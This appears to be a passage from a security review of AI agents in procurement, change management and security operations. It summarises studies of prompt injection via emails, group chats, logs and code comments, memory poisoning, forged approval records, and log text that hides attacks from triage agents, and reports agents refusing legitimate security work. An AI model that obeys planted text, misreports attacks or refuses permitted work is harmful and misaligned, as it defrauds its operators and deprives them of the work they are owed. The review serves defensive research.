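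An anomaly detector learns what an account normally does and raises an alert when its behaviour differs. A procurement agent normally approves payments, so a hijacked approval may not trigger an alert. The agencies warn in their guidance that, until there is a confirmed anomaly, models tuned to normal behaviour are ineffective against an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity. Their warning is about stolen identities, but it applies at least as well to a hijacked agent, which acts under its own identity.

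Even a good detector has trouble with rare events. Suppose that 1 action in 100,000 is hijacked, and that a detector catches 90% of hijacked actions and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alert is right is

P(hijacked | alert) = (0.9 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0009

Suppose one in 100,000 actions is hijacked, and the detector flags 90% of hijacked actions and 1% of normal ones. In 100,000 actions, it would flag about 1,000 normal ones, so only about one alert in 1,100 would be correct. A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have to review about 100 alerts daily to find a real attack about once every eleven days.

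Catching more attacks barely changes this. Even if the detector caught every attack, only one in 1,000 alerts would be correct, because there are so many normal actions that could be flagged by mistake. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 normal actions. Blocking flagged actions automatically would save reviewers work, but it would also stop 1,000 legitimate actions for every attack.

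An alert is more likely to be right if the company checks only the actions where an attack would do the most damage. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 actions change a supplier's bank details, and the hijacked action is one of them. The same detector, applied only to those 1,000, would raise about ten false alarms, and about one alert in 12 would be right. However, hijacked actions of other kinds would go unexamined.

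David C suggests that failed tool calls may also reveal an attack early, since attackers will probably have to refine it before it works. This would help most against someone who does not yet know what the agent is allowed to do. An attacker who asks only for things the agent does every day may cause no failed calls.

### Audit logs

The log in the procurement scenario accurately records that the agent approved the payments from its own account, and when. But an investigator needs to know why the agent approved them, and an ordinary log has no field for the reason.

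Surapani and colleagues call it an attribution gap when the system can identify which account made a call but nobody can trace the call to a task that a human authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations said they could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The question covered tracing actions in general, and the other 72% may be able to do so in some environments.

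The gap has several causes. Reid and colleagues mention agents that share one service account, and agents that work for many people without recording whom each task was for. Better records would solve both problems. Reid and colleagues also describe harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions, with no single decisive step. The agencies describe a similar scenario, in which separate planning, retrieval and execution agents jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each agent has a narrow scope, and the logs are fragmented. Recording everything would only partly help, because agents produce long, repetitive logs in which the useful part is hard to find.

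A log can also be the target. In the patching scenario, the agent deletes the firewall logs, destroying evidence that an investigator might need for some other purpose. It could not have done this if the logs had been stored where it had no write access.

If a log records what the agent read, what task it was doing and for whom, the company can trace a payment to a sentence in an attachment. It could then recognise the hijacking and look for other messages from the same sender, although this would not recover the money.

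### The authorization context

Each of these controls tests some of the facts that make an action proper and takes the rest for granted. Shi and Mou (2026), in *When Approval Becomes Execution*, write the facts out as a tuple, an ordered list of fields:

C = (requester, approver, resource, action, recipient, purpose)

The list contains fields that established policies would normally need to check, and is not offered as a new model of access control. It is meant to show which fields get lost when an agent carries a request from one system to another. A payment's amount has no field of its own, so it has to count as part of the action.

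An approval binds a field if the system rejects the approval when that field differs from the approved value. Suppose a manager approves an £8,000 payment to a laptop repair company, and the approval system issues a token that records the manager's name, the budget and the action "pay £8,000". The token doesn't bind the payee, so the payment system will accept it for any £8,000 payment from that budget, including one to an attacker's account, even though the manager only considered paying the repair company.

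In general, if an approval for context C binds only the fields in a set B, it is valid for every context that agrees with C on B. Each field left out of B makes this set larger:

- Without the requester, anyone who gets hold of the approval can use it.
- Without the approver, the system can't tell whether the person who agreed had authority over this matter.
- Without the resource, permission to open one contract also opens the others.
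- Without the action, permission to read a file may serve to export or change it.
- Without the recipient, the money or document can go to anyone.
- Without the purpose, an approval for one job can serve another that looks the same in every other field.

In Shi and Mou's tests on a simulated office system, 8 of 9 repeat runs completed a protected operation using an approval that was not tied to its full context. The study covered only three document tasks.

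Five of the fields can be compared with stored values. Purpose is harder to check because companies seldom store it in a form that a payment system can use, and Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary for it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes converting the user's authorisation into a grant that states the purpose and the permitted operations and destinations. An agent can pass on a narrower grant to another agent but never a wider one. This rule would have preserved the read-only restriction in the invoice example. The proposal relies on a trusted component to translate the user's intent into the right grant, and a grant that is too broad would again let hijacked actions pass.

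### What happens when the model gets the context

In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether supplying the missing context would help. They first examined the code of four related open-source systems for running agents, including OpenClaw. None of the four gives the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user may do. The researchers also found no check that related a tool call to the user's permissions or to the source of the text that prompted it. Apart from a few tools reserved for the owner, the model itself had to decide what was authorised. OpenClaw's developers state that they designed it as a personal assistant with one trusted operator, so the lack of such checks is less surprising there than it would be in a company's procurement system.

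Siu and colleagues then gave ten models 135 pairs of requests in a simulated consulting firm. The requests in each pair had the same wording, document and tool, but differed in one fact about authorisation, such as whether the system had verified the document's author or whether the user had permission for the action. A model passed a pair only if it carried out the authorised request and refused the other, so a model that refused everything would score zero.

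Without the context, the two requests in each pair looked identical to the models. They carried out both requests in 55% of pairs. They passed 5.8% of pairs, which reflects random variation in their answers. When the system labelled each document's source and listed the user's permissions, the pass rate rose to 49%. A company's systems could supply both pieces of information, but the models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, still failed about half the pairs.

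The researchers also calculated that the pass rate would rise only to 63% if the software around the model blocked every unauthorised call. The remaining failures were legitimate requests that the models did not complete, often because they treated the material as too sensitive even though the user had permission. Blocking calls can't fix these failures, so a company that adds strict checks may find its agent safer but still not very useful.

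The test was limited because Siu and colleagues ran each scenario only once and used simulated tools. Some of the correct answers also assume that a colleague with a verified identity may give the agent tasks through a document, which not every company would accept. The perfect block is an idealisation too. It could enforce permissions by checking a list, but to stop planted text it would have to identify which document caused the call, and access lists don't contain that information.

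### Whether excessive permissions are the real fault

A security manager could reply that none of this is new, since the agent had too much access, nobody reviewed it, and the company trusted a tool it should have checked. The agencies' guidance similarly describes AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and tells organisations to protect them within their existing security frameworks, using proven principles such as defence in depth and identity and access management. Surapani and colleagues also say that none of the principles in their review is new. Hardy's compiler, which contained no language model, went wrong because someone gave it a broad permission for a narrow need.

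This view explains the patching scenario almost completely. An agent does not need the right to delete firewall logs to install patches, and checking the insider's own permissions would have stopped the request. The view also explains much of the procurement scenario. An agent that handles approvals and vendor emails has no obvious need to rewrite contracts, and without permission to do so it could not have changed them for anyone.

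A company that wants an agent to approve payments has to give it permission to do so. Once the agent has only the access it needs, least privilege cannot restrict it further. Any further protection has to come from tying each payment to a recipient and a reason that someone else has recorded. Accountants have long applied this principle to people, but according to the guidance itself, governance designed for humans does not always carry over to agents.

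The old principles still hold, but applying them to agents takes more than tighter settings. Surapani and colleagues compare the places where a company could put the check and find a weakness in each. A check close to the model has access to the task and the documents behind a request, but it is easier to bypass. A check inside the payment system can reliably block a request, but it often receives little more than a valid credential and the requested operation. For the payment system's check to work, the company has to send the context with the request, in a form that neither the agent nor anyone who writes to it can alter.

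## Experiments on agents that handle approvals, purchases and changes

The planted-text experiments published in 2025 and 2026 mostly test general assistants that can send money, change security settings or merge code, so the tests only partly resemble a company's own procedures. Developers have since replaced all the models named in these experiments with newer ones.

### How the text reaches the agent

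Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested OpenClaw with five language models. They ran it on a rented server with working test accounts for email, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, the files of an invented user, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small real balance. Playing the attacker, they could write an email, a file that the user would ask the agent to work through, a message in a group chat, an online tutorial or a public code package. Each attack had one of five aims:

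- send a small payment to the attacker;
- turn off the server's firewall and automatic security updates;
- run an unknown script;
- forward a summary of private emails;
- find files related to the wallet and email the findings out.

The researchers tested each model on 169 cases. An attack counted as successful only if the planted content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's aim. A language model judged each run, and the researchers also checked for traces such as sent emails, transactions and changed settings.

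| Channel (cases per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Code package (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| File (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Online tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All channels (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

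The channel affected the results more than the model did. In the group chats, all five models did everything a stranger asked, including the payment and the firewall change, on all three chat services. Much of the fault lay in the software around the model. OpenClaw gave group messages the same role tag as its owner's messages, while it tagged emails and files as tool results. A model that followed the tags perfectly would therefore have treated the stranger's requests as the owner's. Zhao and colleagues also kept OpenClaw's default setting, which lets any member of a group address the agent. A company whose staff talk to a change-management agent in a shared channel could have the same problem, and switching to a better model might not fix it.

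The code packages are a different kind of attack because the harmful behaviour was in the code and ran when the agent installed or imported it. Those four cases measure whether an agent will install unfamiliar software more than whether it obeys planted text. The results for emails and files are more informative about invoices and tickets, but they are less precise than they look. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, and the email rates of 2% and 6% correspond to one and three successes.

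Automation platforms also carry outsiders' text into agents' prompts, on a much larger scale. GitHub Actions runs a preset series of steps when an event occurs in a code project, such as someone filing a problem report. n8n does the same across business applications such as email, forms and databases. Organisations add agents to these workflows to sort reports, review code or move data.

In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for workflows of this kind that an outsider could hijack. Their attacker had no role in the project or workspace and could do only what an ordinary outside user can, such as post a comment, propose code, submit a form or send an email. An attack succeeded if the agent used its legitimate abilities during a normal run to leak a credential, read or change data closed to outsiders, or send a request of the attacker's choosing to a connected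 service. The researchers built a tool that works out whether outside text can reach the agent, how the workflow presents that text to the model and what the agent can do. The tool then revises the attack until it works.

It identified 4,174 GitHub workflows and eight n8n templates that an outsider could hijack. The workflows and templates relied on 15 widely used GitHub components, including the official ones for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and on two official n8n components. In Google's component for Gemini CLI, text in a comment could make the agent disclose a credential despite restrictions in the prompt and on the commands it could run. Google has fixed that flaw. Google, GitHub, Anthropic and Snowflake were among the companies that paid rewards for the findings.

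The 4,174 figure is a count of vulnerable workflows, not an attack success rate. It averages roughly 280 workflows per GitHub component, which suggests that many of them share the same few weaknesses. If so, fixing one component could protect hundreds of workflows. The eight n8n templates are starting points that companies can copy, so their number does not indicate how many companies run them. The study is still the strongest evidence in this section that the conditions for hijacking exist in working change procedures, because Fendley and colleagues examined workflows that other people had written for their own use.

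### When the agent reads it

An approval agent reads several documents and records in turn. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested whether the position of planted text in that sequence affects whether an attack succeeds. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already outdated at the time. The agent had 20 invented office tasks involving calendars, emails, files, access permissions and deletions, each with a planned sequence of three tool calls. The attacker controlled what one tool returned. An attack succeeded if the attacker's chosen target, such as an email address or a file path, appeared in an action the agent took.

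With the text in the first tool's reply, 12 of the 20 attacks succeeded. The number fell to four at the second position, two at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. Rashidi separates two causes:

success rate = P(agent reads the text) × P(agent follows it, having read it)

- First position: 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60
- Second position: 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20
- Third position: 0.35 × 0.29 = 0.10

Most of the drop between the first two positions happened because the agent finished its task before it reached the planted text. The fourth and fifth positions lay beyond the planned sequence, so the agent reached them in only five runs, and it ignored the text each time. In runs where the agent did read the text, it also followed it less often at later positions, but this could be chance because only seven runs reached the text at each of the second and third positions.

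Text planted deep in a process can still be harmful. If company rules require an agent to open every attachment before it approves a claim, the agent will read the planted text wherever it is. An outsider's document also often starts the approval, which puts the text at the beginning of the process, where the attack worked best.

Rashidi suggests that checking only the first tool's reply would catch 12 of the 18 successful attacks. This holds only if attackers spread their text evenly over the positions, as the experiment did. In the four tasks that involved finding and reading files, three attacks succeeded at the second position.

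Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted text in none of its 100 attacked runs, but this overstates its resistance. In nine of the 20 runs at the first position, it called no tools and so never saw the text. Not opening an invoice protects an agent from text planted in it, but also prevents the agent from processing it. Haiku used at least one tool in the other 11 runs and resisted every time. With so few runs, the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about a quarter.

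The wording of the planted text probably also made a difference. Depending on which of four styles was used, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in five to 15 of 20 runs. Rashidi reports no statistically significant effect, but compared each style only with a single reference style. Comparing the most and least successful styles directly gives p ≈ 0.004 on Fisher's exact test. Changing the agent's step limit between three, five and seven had almost no effect. The four studies together comprised 460 runs with simulated tools.

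With memory poisoning, text planted in one session can affect what an assistant does in a later one. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested assistants that store facts about their users and recall them in later conversations. The attacker could not see or edit the memory and could only write into material that the user would give the assistant, such as a document or web page. The attacker tried to make the assistant store a false fact about the user, such as a standing preference for where to send exported files.

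The attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the false memory, retrieves it in a later session, and acts on it. To test storage, the researchers combined documents such as legal filings, code and financial transcripts with false memories to make 700 cases, 200 of which were meant to influence an agent's actions. To test retrieval and action, they started a new conversation without the original document. They tested the actions in a simulated OpenClaw environment. Because the delay was only a change of session, the experiment doesn't show how well the effect would last over weeks of ordinary use.

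GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories meant to influence actions. Measured from planting the memory to its later effect, the attack changed the assistant's behaviour as intended in 41.0–73.9% of conversational tests and in up to 66% of agent tasks close to the subject of the false memory. A separate program managed the memory in these end-to-end tests. Their results are safer to cite than the paper's range of 60–89%, which is the share of retrieved memories that led to the attacker's action according to the abstract, but the retrieval rate according to the introduction.

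Pulipaka and colleagues refined their attack text by automated search, so the rates apply to an attacker who prepares in advance. They also studied assistants that remember one person's preferences. A company's approval agent might store a note that somebody had already verified a supplier's bank details. If the note were false, it could affect every later payment to that supplier. They did not test this case, but their experiment makes it plausible. Such an attack would be hard to investigate, because the log of the harmful task would contain the false memory but not the document it came from.

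### False approvals and forged records

An attacker may plant text in an approval process claiming that somebody has already approved the request. One of LivePI's ten text-based techniques is to invent a trail of completed reviews, and another is to claim falsely that the user agreed to the action earlier. Each technique accounts for 15 cases per model, spread over emails, files and tutorials. In Shi and Mou's tests, by contrast, the approvals were genuine but not tied to their full context.

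Zhao and colleagues give success rates by channel, not by technique. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only once in the 150 cases on those three channels, so at most one of the 30 false approvals worked. Attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 succeeded 27, 31 and 28 times, so the totals don't show whether false approvals worked better or worse than the other techniques on these models.

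A claim of approval in the body of an email is still recognisably the sender's claim. It would be more convincing if it seemed to come from the company's own system. Agents rely on data that the system generates, such as the sender of a message, the role of a commenter or the record of which tools they have already used. In agent data injection, an outsider's text imitates such data and the model mistakes it for the real thing. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe the difference from a planted command formally. Let M be the model, I its instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data, and A the text that an attacker adds to U:

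- Planted command: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)
- Forged data: M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

When an attacker plants a command, the model acts as though the attacker had written part of its instructions, whereas a model given forged data still does its assigned task but relies on false facts.

The researchers tested both attacks on an agent running GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Edelman and colleagues also used. The agent had 96 ordinary tasks involving email, chat, files, banking and travel, and the attacker could write only in fields that an outsider would normally control, such as the body of a message. When the model's own training was the only defence, about half of the 108 attacks with forged data succeeded, compared with almost none of the 935 planted commands. In simpler tests without a full agent, each of the six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google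 accepted forged data in roughly a third of cases or more.

This contrast probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack. The planted commands came from AgentDojo's 2024 collection, and developers have had time to train models against attacks like them. Choi and colleagues wrote the forged data specially for their study and assumed that the attacker knows the format of the agent's data. Some successful attacks also only put a false value, such as a wrong total, in the agent's final answer and led to no harmful action. The safest conclusion is that resistance to familiar planted commands doesn't carry over to forged data.

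In a change-management case from the same study, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three agents that write and review software, were each asked to review a proposed code change and merge it if it was safe. The outsider who proposed the change also wrote its description, and a forged record in that description led the agents to merge harmful code that they had not inspected. The evidence of the review came from the person whose work was under review, a weakness similar to that of an approving agent that has only the information the first agent sent.

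Whether this is goal hijacking depends on the definition. The agents' goal was still to merge safe code, so the case may fail the first condition of the auditors' rule in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*. It fits the broader definition in *The Agent Incident Registry* because the attacker's content redirected the agents' decision. A company that monitors its agents only for changes in their goals could miss such an attack.

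### Purchases

Controlled experiments provide little evidence about company procurement. The payment in LivePI was a tiny cryptocurrency transfer that involved no supplier, order or invoice. Zanolini's experiments did concern payment approval, but they tested the checkers more than the buying agent. Yet procurement may be where attackers least need a planted command. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a design for securing agents, makes this point about bank transfers. In its example, an agent can follow the plan exactly as its user intended and still pay an attacker if it takes the account number from data the attacker controls.

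The largest experiment on buying agents concerns consumer purchases. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built for Microsoft, in which customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for restaurant meals or contractors' services. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

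The researchers measured how well the customers did:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer required and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the usual price of the items. If a meal usually costs $20, a customer who gets everything they required for $18 gains $22. If the agent pays $18 for a meal that lacks one required item, the customer loses $18.

Businesses wrote their own descriptions, so the researchers could test manipulation through invented awards, fabricated reviews, frightening claims about competitors, and two strengths of prompt injection. The finding most relevant to procurement is that, even without an attack, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, total customer utility fell by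 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses they found.

A company that asks an agent to collect quotes could have the same problem. A supplier might win the contract just by replying first, and an injection detector would have nothing to detect. This is poor purchasing rather than goal hijacking, but the two would be hard to tell apart from the list of purchases alone. Showing the agent all the bids together after a deadline would at least remove the reward for speed. Bansal and colleagues used invented data and simple orders, without the approved supplier lists, contracts and second approvers that a company would normally have, so their figures should not be read as estimates for procurement.

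OWASP's FinBot is a training exercise in which players try to manipulate an agent that processes suppliers' invoices. It can teach staff how such an attack works, but it is not a controlled experiment and does not measure how often attacks succeed.

A better test of procurement agents would adapt the paired design that Siu and colleagues used in *SudoBench*. The agent would receive honest and fraudulent invoices that differ in one fact, along with the purchase orders and delivery records needed to check that fact. Researchers would then count both wrongful payments and honest invoices left unpaid.

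### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

LivePI's overall rates run from 10.7% to 29.6%. *“Safe” LLMs, Unsafe Agents* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 40% to 75% for similar agents, across five leading models and 2,520 trials. The two studies used different workplaces, and Wei and colleagues included a channel that LivePI lacks, the instruction files that teach an agent new skills. These files proved more dangerous than email or web pages. Because of these differences, the gap in rates alone doesn't show that one group tested weaker agents or found better attacks.

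The mix of cases alone can produce a difference of this size. Emails, files and tutorials make up 150 of LivePI's 169 cases. With the same agent behaviour, the range would be 30.4% to 52.4% if each of LivePI's five channels had equal weight, and 0.7% to 20.7% if only the emails, files and tutorials counted.

The studies also differ in what they count and in how much help the attacker had.

| Study | What the result measures | What counts as success | How the researchers made the attacks |
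|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Share of 169 cases per model | The agent achieves the attacker's aim under the influence of the planted content | Mostly fixed templates, selected in pilot runs |
| Rashidi | Share of 20 tasks at each position, including runs where the agent never read the text | The attacker's target appears in an action | Fixed text for each task |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Share of cases that pass one stage, or all three | The false memory changes behaviour in a later session | A reusable template, refined by automated search |
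| Choi and colleagues | Share of 108 attacks | An unwanted action or a false value in the answer | Forged data in a format the attacker knows |
| Fendley and colleagues | Number of vulnerable workflows | A leaked credential, or forbidden access or requests | Text fitted to each workflow and revised after failures |

Even a single set of runs can give very different rates, depending on which runs are counted. Rashidi's result for the second position is 20% of all runs but 57% of those in which the agent read the text. The 20% figure is more useful for estimating losses in those particular tasks, and the 57% figure for judging the model.

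The number of attempts also matters. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models without the user noticing. Every model failed at least once. The competition's success rates cover all attempts, so a participant who fails 99 times and then finds an attack that works contributes a rate of 1%.

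Comparisons within one study are more reliable, because researchers can change one thing while keeping the model, the workplace and the definition of success the same. The result still depends on which attacks they try. In the same simulated workplace, AgentDojo's planted commands had a success rate close to zero against GPT-5.2, while forged data worked about half the time.

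## Experiments on agents that read security logs and alerts

An agent in a security operations centre has to read text that attackers wrote, because that text is often the evidence. A company could remove suspicious wording from an invoice and lose little, but removing it from logs may destroy evidence of an attack, including the planted text itself.

Attackers can also easily get text to the agent. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single web request can carry both an attempted break-in and the text meant to hide it. The company's own logging then delivers both to the agent.

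The first experiments on security agents tested agents that scan other systems for weaknesses and read whatever those systems send back. *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking the AI Hackers via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports a 100% success rate against such agents across 14 variants of its attack. These agents do not triage a company's alerts, so the result is weak evidence about agents in a security operations center. Soon afterwards, in September 2025, the security company LevelBlue described how text planted in logs could falsify the summary an analyst sees. It later named the vendor involved as Microsoft, which did not think the problem needed immediate servicing. GhostJacking, an attack that SC Media reported from the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, also used planted error logs, in this case against agents connected to commercial monitoring services.

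Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the same conference, catalogued which attacker-controlled fields survive the journey into a production log system and tested whether text in them steers the agents there. The poster's abstract gives no success rates, but it separates four outcomes that other studies often mix:

- the agent dismisses a real attack;
- it sends people after a false lead;
- it cannot complete the analysis;
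- it takes a harmful action with its own tools.

A triage agent needs powerful permissions to take a harmful action, but it can dismiss an attack with only the permission to close or summarise alerts, which is the least a company can give it.

### Missed attacks without any planted text

Agents dismiss many real attacks even when nobody has tried to hide them. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity through a working log system. An agent running on GPT-4.1 received 1,247 alerts one at a time, 225 of them from an attack, and searched the logs before dismissing or escalating each one. The researchers tried five ways of organising the investigation, from a single pass to several independent attempts with a majority vote. The best of the five dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the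 worst dismissed 70.2%.

Many of these mistakes followed searches that returned nothing. The version that chose each search based on the previous one dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The agents tended to treat an empty result as a sign that nothing had happened, though it may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision reduced accuracy. One version corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

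Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which separate agents investigate, object and decide, and in which dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. With the same model, it missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to humans. They designed it after studying failures on these same alerts, so it may do less well on new ones. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that much of the 40% came from how the agent investigated.

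All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. An attack that sets off dozens of alerts can still be noticed when 40% of them are dismissed, so the share of alerts dismissed exaggerates how many attacks a company would miss. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, counted whole attacks instead, in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Detection software had caught 39 attacks before Gemini 4 filtered the alerts. The filtering cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day but left 12 of the 39 attacks with no open alert. A cheaper Gemini model left 17 with none.

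An attacker facing such a filter has a fair chance of escaping notice even without planting text. These figures are also a baseline for the experiments with planted text, because a dismissed attack counts as a successful injection only if the agent would have caught it without that text.

### Planted text that hides an attack

Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini, the small model that Rashidi also used, as an analyst's assistant with no tools. They tested every combination of four attack strategies, four levels of defence and three tasks (classifying a log entry, summarising it or recommending a response), for a total of 48 conditions. Each condition had 200 invented log entries, 120 of them malicious, and the attack text was placed in a field that an outsider could write to.

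They report three findings:

1. Direct commands to disregard the evidence failed. The model did not classify a single malicious entry as harmless because of them. False claims of authority did much better, and 68% of malicious entries passed as harmless when there was no defence.
2. Summaries were the most vulnerable task. Text that imitated the structure of trusted output spoiled 96% of them without a defence and 38% under the strictest one. A summary counted as spoiled if it left out the attack or played it down, even if it never called the entry harmless.
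3. Defences helped but left a gap. The average success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the strictest.

The averages in the third finding understate the danger because they include a strategy that failed in every condition. An attacker who used the most effective strategy for each task would have succeeded 68% of the time on average without a defence and 30% with the strictest defence. The study did not test malicious entries without planted text, but the model would probably have missed few of them by itself, since the failed strategies led to no wrong classifications. Most of the 68% is therefore likely to be the effect of the attack.

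These percentages are not a reliable guide to current products, because they come from one old, small model that read synthetic logs one at a time, and the attacker could not learn from failures. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, calibrated on earlier publications, which predicted a 92% success rate for direct commands. The rate against the real model was 0%. Their own figures could go out of date in the same way.

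The first finding does hold on a newer model. Canale planted fixed instructions in fields that an attacker controls, and Gemini 4 closed no case because of them. An automated attacker then wrote plausible explanations for the suspicious activity, trying again after receiving only the verdict. Gemini 4 had already dismissed four of 28 cases with nothing planted. The attacker got it to dismiss four of the other 24 on the first attempt, but no more in up to three further attempts. The cheaper model dismissed 15 of 27 cases within eight attempts. Over 80% of the attempts led the models to label the case malicious, so repeated attempts would probably attract attention.

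Files, like logs, can carry such explanations. *ALIBI* (2026) placed self-justifying text inside malicious programs and had language models analyse them. The most resistant model treated the justification as suspicious and checked it against the program's structure. A log entry often gives an agent less to check, though the agent could still look for a claimed maintenance job in the company's change records.

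In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were adversarial. They report an average attack success rate of 83.4%, about three times the undefended average in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. However, their attackers had four aims: hiding activity, raising false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output. An agent that resists one of these attacks may fail against another, so the gap does not show that production models are weaker than gpt-4o-mini.

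### False leads

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested whether planted text could put an attacker's email address into a security summary as the contact for an incident. A report sent to that address would misdirect the investigation and reveal to the attacker what the company knew. The system retrieved the log entries that seemed most relevant to the analyst's question, and one of five small open models summarised them. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%).

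That average hides a sharp divide. There were nine conditions with 250 runs each, three for each size of log collection.

| Logs in the collection | One poisoned entry | One entry disguised as a relevant event | Several poisoned entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 55.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

Two conditions with ten logs produced 290 of the 362 successes. The success rate was 43% with collections of ten logs and less than 1% with collections of 100. In two of the four conditions with no successes, the system never retrieved the poisoned entry, so those conditions don't show whether the models would have followed it. In the other two, the system retrieved the entry every time, but the models did not follow it.

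A large collection of events is poor protection in practice because analysts narrow it down. For example, an analyst investigating a suspicious login may ask for a summary of the ten events around it. Rates also differed among the five models, from 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini to 26.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Emerging Evaluations Project warns against simply choosing the model with the lowest rate, since a model may ignore planted text because it follows instructions or reads noisy logs poorly.

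False leads can also make an agent suspect legitimate software. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia, Nakajima (2026) demonstrated this on an agent that examines compromised computers. The agent reported a legitimate scheduled task as suspicious and invented reasons for suspecting it. Nakajima did not measure how often this works.

### Analysis prevented

Few experiments cover attacks that stop an agent from reaching any conclusion, and the clearest evidence concerns program code rather than logs. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each refused in all three trials to help with readable code that contained functions resembling malware. Opus also refused in all five trials when the code contained no malware but the request was framed as security work. It never refused when given the same code without that framing.

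A refusal of this kind comes from safety training, which teaches models to avoid helping with malware, but a SOC agent's routine work requires such help. There are far too few trials to estimate a refusal rate. A company would notice a refusal more easily than a false verdict, as long as the alert stays open and someone sees it. The practical danger is a backlog of alerts that people have to clear by hand.

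### Planted commands that agents carry out

The studies so far mostly concern what an agent concludes. *LogJack* (Harsh Shah, 2026) tested agents that could also act. The agents read cloud logs, error reports and similar records to find the cause of a fault, and had tools for running commands on the company's systems. This job is closer to IT operations than to alert triage, but the logs are much the same. Thirty-two records contained a harmful command presented as a fix, such as one that widened an account's permissions, and another ten described ordinary errors. Each of eight models handled every record five times, and the test software intercepted the agents' commands before they could run.

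| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command with harmless records | Ran the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
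| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never carried out the planted command in 160 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. But it ran some other command that the test classed as dangerous in 19.4% of the attacked cases and in none of the harmless ones. Shah classified commands by matching patterns and did not validate the patterns, so some of these commands may have been reasonable investigative steps. Claude Opus 4.6 ran commands classed as dangerous about as often without an attack as with one, so most of its 15.6% rate under attack may reflect a general tendency to try to fix problems.

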